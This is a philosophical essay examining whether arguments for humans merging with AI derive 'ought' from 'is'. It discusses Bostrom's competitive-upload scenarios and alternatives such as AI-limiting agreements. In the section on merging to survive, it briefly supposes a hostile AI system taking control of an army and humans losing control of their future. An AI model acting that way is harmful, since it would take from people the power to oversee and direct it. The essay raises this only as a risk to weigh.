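Fewer advocates make the is-ought error than one might expect. Many are only predicting, and others say openly what they value.

| Statement | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Altman: the merge probably cannot be stopped | Forecast |
| Rainey and Hochberg: selection might come to act on humans and AI as one unit | Forecast of a possibility |
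| Altman: merging is the best way to avoid conflict | Recommendation based on a stated value, peace between humans and AI |
| McCoy: people must grow along with machines | Recommendation based on a stated value, people keeping power over their lives |
| Mullins: integration should serve human flourishing | Stated value |
| Kurzweil: evolution moves towards intelligence, beauty, creativity and love | Factual claim combined with a stated value |
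| Teilhard: the union of minds leads to God | Factual claim combined with a stated value |
| Page: digital life is the "natural and desirable" next step | Value asserted without a reason |
| Phoenix: merger is the next major transition, and people should merge | Closest to the error |

In published accounts of his talk, Phoenix moves from a series of past transitions to advising people to "eat the AI" without saying why the series is worth continuing. He could repair the argument by giving a reason. Page's phrase is an appeal to nature if he thinks digital life is desirable because it is natural, but there is no error if he simply thinks it is both.

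Kurzweil claims that evolution has in fact led to better things, a claim Moore considered free of fallacy. Hardly anyone would deny that love and beauty are good. But evolution has produced tapeworms as well as poets, so Kurzweil would have to show that it tends towards love and beauty, and that a merger would produce more of them.

A forecast is not an is-ought error, but it can have a similar effect on readers. Those who accept Mullins's assumption that integration is coming, for example, may never ask whether it should happen.

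### The same error in reverse

Opponents of merger can make the same mistake. They might argue that the parts lost their autonomy in past transitions, that people would become parts in a merger with AI, and that people therefore should not merge. Both premises are factual, and the conclusion is about what people should do, so it does not follow. If people have given up their independence in all the ideal worlds, the premises can still be true, but the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that it would be bad for people to lose their autonomy. Many more people would accept this than would agree that evolution's direction is good, but it is still a value claim, and the history of mitochondria cannot establish it.

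The argument also shifts the meaning of "autonomy" from a part's ability to live outside the collective to a person's ability to run their own life. If the missing premise is about people running their own lives, opponents need evidence from how people live with AI that a merger would take that ability away.

Some opponents might call a merger unnatural, but that is also an appeal to nature, and it would count against eyeglasses and vaccines too. Torres's objection that uploading would replace humans with a new species is stronger, because many people would care about that consequence. But it counts against uploading only if humanity's survival matters in itself, or if the replacement would harm people who exist now.

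Huxley judged the results of evolution by whether they helped people, and by that standard some of them, such as parents looking after their children, deserve support. Opponents of merger therefore also can't use his lecture to argue that people should always resist what evolution favours.

Opponents of merger rely on a value premise even if they argue only that the burden of proof falls on those who want to change the human condition. That argument assumes that people ought to leave things as they are unless they have a good reason to change them. This rule may be wise, especially when a change would be hard to undo, but opponents have to defend it, just as advocates have to defend the claim that evolution's direction is good.

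## Can an added value premise make the argument work?

Advocates can repair the argument for merger by adding a premise about why merger is valuable. They might hold that complexity is good in itself, that evolution's direction gives people a purpose, that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, that merging is the best way to survive more capable AI, or that it would make people's lives better. The argument then depends on whether the added premise is true. The premises about survival and better lives are the most plausible, and they depend least on the history of life.

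### Progress by what standard?

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala believed that evolution had produced progress, but only by standards that people choose. He distinguished the descriptive claim that something has changed in one direction from the judgment that the change is an improvement. He makes this distinction in *Human Evolution and Progress*, an abstract from CARTA, a Californian centre for research on human origins. Bacteria, for instance, can make all their own components, whereas people must get some from other organisms, so the line from bacteria to people has gone backwards by the standard of self-sufficiency.

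Ayala gave more weight to an organism's ability to gather information about its surroundings and respond flexibly, and humans rank highest by that standard. McShea's warning about choosing measures because humans score well on them may apply here.

In *Francisco J. Ayala*, Moya and Latorre (2024) write that Ayala thought a "better" lineage could mean one that is more efficient, more abundant or more complex. They stress that none of these is moral goodness. A lineage can become more complex without becoming something people should want more of. According to *Science and Progress*, anyone who claims progress has to choose a feature by which to order organisms and then decide which end of the order counts as improvement. Biologists can measure the feature, but they can't determine from the measurements which end is better.

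In *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, De Cesare (2026) argues that a kind of value, "organic value", lets biologists speak meaningfully of improvements in living things. De Cesare applies it mainly to adaptation, and tentatively suggests evolvability as a standard of progress for life as a whole. But people have no reason to promote some adaptive improvements, such as a mosquito getting better at biting them.

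### Complexity or integration as a good in itself

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this premise in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He argued that things are valuable in themselves to the degree that they have organic unity, which is roughly the uniting of varied material into a whole. A good painting has more of it than a random pattern of colours, and an animal has more than a heap of sand. An advocate of merger could add that a person joined with AI would unite more varied material than a person alone.

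The parasite that causes malaria is a hard case for this view. Its ancestor took in an alga, whose own ancestor had taken in a bacterium. The parasite still carries the remains of the alga and needs them to live. If we count former individuals nested inside one another, the parasite has three levels, as many as a human body. It also takes different forms as it moves between mosquitoes and people. Yet malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and if doctors eradicated the parasite, hardly anyone would regret losing such a complex organism.

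A defender can reply that complexity is one good among several, and that the deaths outweigh it. We can test how much complexity matters when nobody gets hurt by imagining two planets where no creature can feel anything. The microbes on one planet have two levels of nesting, and those on the other have three. If the second planet is no better than the first, complexity isn't good in itself. Someone who thinks the second is slightly better still has to explain why such a slight good should count for much in a decision about how people live.

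Integration has the same problem. Suppose a state assigned every child a job at birth, coordinated everyone's work without waste or conflict, and kept most of its people in constant pain. It would be more like a single organism than any present society is, but far worse to live in. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that most people value companies and states only for what they do for somebody, and are content to close them when they do nothing for anyone.

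### Complex societies with nobody in them

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, wrote that paper against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, evolution has led from microbes to minds, and technology from short, poor lives to longer and richer ones, so we can trust both to keep going in good directions. Bostrom answers that the record is a biased sample, because nobody would be here to examine it if life on Earth had died out early. He adds that even a reliable trend can end, and describes two ways complexity could keep increasing while everything people care about disappears.

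In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, people learn to copy their minds into computers, and some of these copies, or uploads, make many more copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can now rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, and hire other modules to put its thoughts into words and manage its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, and those that outsource gradually outcompete them.

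Eventually there may be only single modules or huge colonies of them, with no humanlike minds. The parts would have become simpler as the whole became more complex, much as in McShea's complexity drain. Bostrom worries that nothing in such a society need be conscious, so it could be richer and cleverer than ours with nobody in it to benefit. He doesn't object to minds that run on silicon, since he thinks a conscious machine could matter as much as a person. He also accepts that this future might not happen. If modules worked well only when tailored to one another, for example, the most efficient unit might still resemble a human mind.

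In the "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition favours those who do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Our ancestors enjoyed jokes, music and friendship because these tastes helped them survive and reproduce, but the tastes may not always help. Bostrom argues that today's comforts depend partly on people multiplying slowly and few of them wanting as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a billion after 30 days, whereas an economy growing 5% a year takes 14 years to double. Average income would fall towards subsistence, and an upload that spent time on music would lose out to one that didn't.

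Play might survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail doesn't help him find food, but it shows peahens that he is fit enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that much play would survive this way. Uploads wouldn't need mates, and an auditor could check their abilities with less effort than a display would take. Some displays also use up resources but are worthless or harmful, such as macho posturing that leads to gang violence.

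In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to project their own feelings onto the workers. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but the workers' own suffering or enjoyment is what matters. A world of contented workers would be less bad than the 2004 paper suggests, though it might still lack much that people value.

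In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) is more pessimistic and counts our present inability to hand over all our thinking among the limits that technology could remove. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) expects people to resist losing their humanity, because they want to go on existing and might use advanced AI to perfect the human form instead of leaving it behind. That may be true of most people, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few who would copy themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead, since their copies would soon outnumber everyone else.

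Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He only asks people to stop assuming that evolution will turn out well. The scenarios don't have to be likely to count against the premise. If complexity were good in itself, the society of modules would be a great achievement, and anyone who finds it appalling must be judging it by some other standard.

### Evolution's direction as a purpose

In *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, John Stewart (2008) claims that evolution's direction can tell people what to do with their lives. He thinks evolvability and the scale of cooperation tend to increase as life evolves, because both are useful in almost any environment. The next step, in his view, is a unified global society, which would manage a larger "symbiotic organization" of living things, machines and AI. He compares evolution to the growth of an embryo that can get past a certain stage only if it becomes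 aware of the process and chooses to continue it.

Stewart expects philosophers to accuse him of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and he denies it. He says his conclusions follow from facts together with values that people already hold, the most basic of which is a preference for life over death and oblivion. He argues that life on Earth will eventually perish unless people deliberately advance evolution, so those who prefer life to oblivion should advance it. This is a good answer to Hume's objection, but it makes the argument depend on the value of survival. Evolution's direction matters only as a means to survival, and Stewart has to show that following it is the best means.

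Bacteria are a counterexample, since many of their lineages have lasted for billions of years without joining anything larger. Stewart replies that bacteria on their own are unlikely to outlive the Sun, while a large and inventive civilisation could leave the solar system. That is a fair point about the distant future, but it gives people no reason to hurry and doesn't show that they must merge with machines to build spacecraft. Stewart's more urgent reasons for a global society are war and climate change, and governments could cooperate on both without a merger.

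"Life over oblivion" is also vague about whether the life that continues must be conscious. Bostrom's modules might last for billions of years, but most people who want life to continue want somebody to be there to enjoy it. Stewart says "sufficiently-developed" beings are likely to share this preference, and he compares people who never adopt evolutionary goals to children who can't leave home to go to school. But if anyone who disagrees counts as undeveloped, disagreement can't be evidence that the value isn't universal.

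Stewart's deeper argument is that all of humanity's art, struggles and discoveries will have been for nothing if it fails to keep evolving successfully. Some people do find it inspiring to belong to something that will outlast them, but a doctor who relieves a child's pain has done some good even if nobody remembers it a thousand years later. Having a role in a larger process also doesn't automatically create a duty to fill it. If parents have a child so that someone will run the family farm, the child can still become a dentist. Evolution involves no plan for anyone, so it creates less of a duty than the parents' plan does.

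In a later paper, Stewart writes that evolution's trajectory has "immediate consequences" for what people should do, but he says this of people who have committed themselves to driving the process forward. He first has to give everyone else a reason to make that commitment.

### Richards on evolved altruism

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued more directly from evolution to ethics in "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986). He restated and defended his argument that year in "Justification Through Biological Faith", a reply to critics. Ruse (2017) groups him with Spencer and the biologist Julian Huxley among those who deny or play down the gap between facts and values.

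Richards asks readers to grant that natural selection, acting on families and groups, has made people care about their community's welfare. Just as people have evolved to infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", he argues, they have evolved to infer "I ought to do it" from "this action would benefit the community". On this view, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes "I ought to try to save this child" has reasoned validly. For anyone who doubts this moral rule of inference, Richards offers a more general one. If a creature is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly, and people are fundamentally moral creatures.

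Alan Gewirth, a moral philosopher, objected that evolution also explains murderous impulses. Richards answers that murderous and altruistic impulses come from different kinds of selection and produce different motives, and that only altruistic motives make an act moral. This distinguishes the two causes, but it doesn't explain why people should follow one and resist the other. If Richards chooses altruism because it benefits the community, he is relying on the value he set out to justify. His general rule has a similar weakness, because "ought" can express an expectation rather than a duty, as when we say that a clock ought to strike at noon, given how it works.

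Richards also accepts that an Inca priest who sacrificed a young woman each year for the good of his people could have acted morally, which many readers will find hard to believe. His reason is that evolution gives people the urge to help, while culture gives them beliefs about what helps. He may be right about the priest's motives, but to account for the victim, we need a theory by which the sacrifice was wrong.

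Even if Richards is right, he concludes only that people ought to promote the good of their community. He says nothing about a duty to become more complex or to form larger individuals. Whether a merger with AI would benefit the community is a separate factual question. Under his ethics, people ought to oppose the merger if it would harm most of them, whatever direction evolution had taken.

### Inevitability

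Past transitions give little reason to think a merger is inevitable. If it is, the most sensible case for embracing it is that people waste effort and make themselves miserable when they fight what they can't prevent. Someone who accepts the outcome early can prepare for it.

This is good advice about how to cope, but it has no bearing on whether the outcome is good. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should call that outcome good.

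Ayala (2014), in *Evolution and Value*, adds that an action can have this kind of value only if the person could have done something else. Digestion, for example, is good for people, but they deserve no praise for it because they don't choose to do it. If a merger were unavoidable, people could choose only how it happens, including who owns the technology and which protections to demand.

However, advocates usually mean only that a merger is very likely, which leaves a choice. Shapiro likewise argues that replacing people with machines is not inevitable or right just because it is physically possible. He discusses Dan Faggella, who holds that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro asks by what standard the machines would be superior, and why superiority would entitle them to take over.

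Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In Phoenix's prediction, workers get brain chips because they expect their colleagues to have them. Bostrom describes a similar effect among rival powers, where a country that expected to lose to harder-working competitors might cut back on everything it valued before anyone had overtaken it. People who doubt such forecasts therefore have a practical reason to say so.

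### Merging in order to survive

Altman's argument makes no is-ought error, because it starts from the premise that survival and peace are valuable. Its success depends on whether merging would protect people and whether anything else would protect them better.

Much depends on what kind of merger Altman has in mind. A close friendship with a chatbot, which he lists as one form, would not stop a hostile system from taking control of an army. A brain implant might help if it let people understand and oppose such a system. But the AI would be improving too, and if it did more and more of the thinking, the person attached to it might contribute little except permission. A rival system without a person attached might work faster.

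Bostrom's outsourcers face this difficulty because they can win the competition only by giving up the human abilities they wanted to protect. He warns that some of the beings who still cared about art or love might survive only by losing those interests or permanently suppressing them. A merger that preserved people's bodies or data but removed their ability to want anything for themselves would not be the kind of survival that makes Altman's premise attractive.

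Past transitions are relevant to the question only as evidence of what happens to the parts that join a larger unit. Joining one has protected the mitochondrion's lineage, but newer microbes have replaced many insect symbionts. These cases raise the question of how long a merged system would keep needing its human part. We can't use them to estimate the probability that the human part would be replaced, because bacteria differ from people in almost every way that matters here.

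The alternatives matter as much, because an advocate can't establish that merging is best by comparing it only with doing nothing. Suppose people have a 30% chance of keeping control of their future if they stay separate and nobody limits AI, and a 50% chance if they merge. Merging looks better. But suppose an agreement to limit AI would raise the chance to 90%, and an attempt to reach one has even odds of success. If failure leaves people at 30%, working for the agreement gives them a 60% chance overall. Nobody knows the real figures, and different guesses would favour merging.

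Bostrom's own remedy is political. He doesn't expect people to be able to prevent every harmful variant from arising, so he proposes changing which kinds of being flourish. A government could tax outsourcing, for example, and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities. He gives three reasons why markets would not achieve this by themselves:

- Powerful competitors might steal from the others or get laws changed in their own favour.
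- The values of those who care about more than efficiency might change over time, or fail to reach their descendants.
- Each person might hope that others would pay to preserve a worthwhile way of life, so that too few did.

One country acting alone would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that long-term control of evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced. He admits that a singleton could become a permanent worldwide tyranny.

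An advocate of merging can reply that global agreement is unrealistic, whereas people can merge one at a time. But a person who merges alone mainly gains an advantage over those who haven't, which pushes them to merge too and could speed up the competition that made merging seem necessary. Altman's own post ends with a call for worldwide coordination, so he can't dismiss agreements to limit AI merely because they also require it.

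### Better lives by people's own standards

The remaining premise is that people should merge with AI if it would make their lives better, judged by things they already value, such as health, understanding, pleasure and the freedom to run their own affairs. Bostrom fears unguided evolution but has defended the hope of such improvement. In *Transhumanist Values*, he describes human nature as unfinished and hopes that people will use technology responsibly to remake it "in desirable ways". In his *Letter from Utopia* (2010), an imagined future self tells the reader how good its life is "that you may choose it for yourself".

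These views are consistent with his 2004 paper. He wants people to choose changes because the results would be good, and he fears changes that spread by winning a competition, whether or not anyone benefits.

The case for particular devices can be strong. An implant that let a paralysed woman speak again would improve her life by her own standards, without making her part of a new individual. The same implant would be much harder to defend if an employer required it, or if its maker could switch it off when she stopped paying. People would have to judge each proposal by its effects on the user and on everyone else, and by whether the user could refuse.

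Consent is harder to judge when a device changes what people want. Someone might dislike the idea of sharing their thoughts with an AI, receive an implant that removes the dislike, and then report complete satisfaction. Their later approval would be poor evidence that the change was good for them, because the device produced it. Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before changing yourself, you give people you trust the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered you in a way you wouldn't have approved of beforehand. He adds that an upload could give this power to a copy of itself.

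A safety pact has problems of its own. Your earlier self may have been wrong, like a child who is certain they will never like olives, and reversing the change might destroy something the new person loves. A pact would work best for changes that people can make gradually and undo without losing much. It could not help a child who received an implant before they were old enough to have a view, or workers who agreed only because they would otherwise lose their jobs.

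The history of life provides little evidence here, because how cells acquired mitochondria doesn't show whether a person would be glad to have joined with AI. Medical trials and testimony from long-term implant users would be far better evidence. Advocates who think a merger would improve lives could drop the major transitions from their case without weakening it.

### What evolutionary facts can do in ethics

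Philosophers use evolution for several purposes that are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes between explaining how moral behaviour arose, trying to derive moral guidance from evolution, and addressing questions about the nature of morality. An explanation of why people care for their children, for instance, doesn't establish how much they owe to strangers.

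Ayala compares morality with language. People evolved the ability to speak, but evolution didn't determine whether they would speak Spanish or Chinese. He thinks they likewise evolved the ability to make moral judgements but got most of their norms from culture. Biology does set some limits, since values that run completely against it can't last long. The Shakers, an American religious group, required all their members to be celibate, so the group could continue only by recruiting. It once had several thousand members and has almost died out. A whole society couldn't live by the Shakers' rule for long, but that doesn't show they were wrong to live by it.

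Evolutionary facts can inform decisions about AI in the same limited way, by showing what people might lose if they follow a plan. Aphids came to need a bacterium partly because it was always there, which suggests that people who never practise working without AI may lose the ability to do so, even if the AI does nothing to make them dependent. Whether that gives them a reason to keep practising depends on whether they value the ability.

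They can also help people judge what is feasible. Selection can't act on human-AI pairs unless new pairs resemble old ones, so a government that wanted to prevent a new kind of individual could stop parents from passing trained AI systems on to their children. A government that wanted to create one would have to ensure that parents kept passing these systems on for centuries.

Biology is perhaps most useful for thinking about side effects. In the model by Lynch and colleagues, selfish symbionts succeeded when they could move between hosts, which is a warning about AI systems whose users can easily switch. The comparison doesn't prove that such systems will exploit people, since customers can leave a bad product and governments can regulate it. But regulators could use it to decide what to measure, such as whether the systems that spread fastest also leave their users better off.
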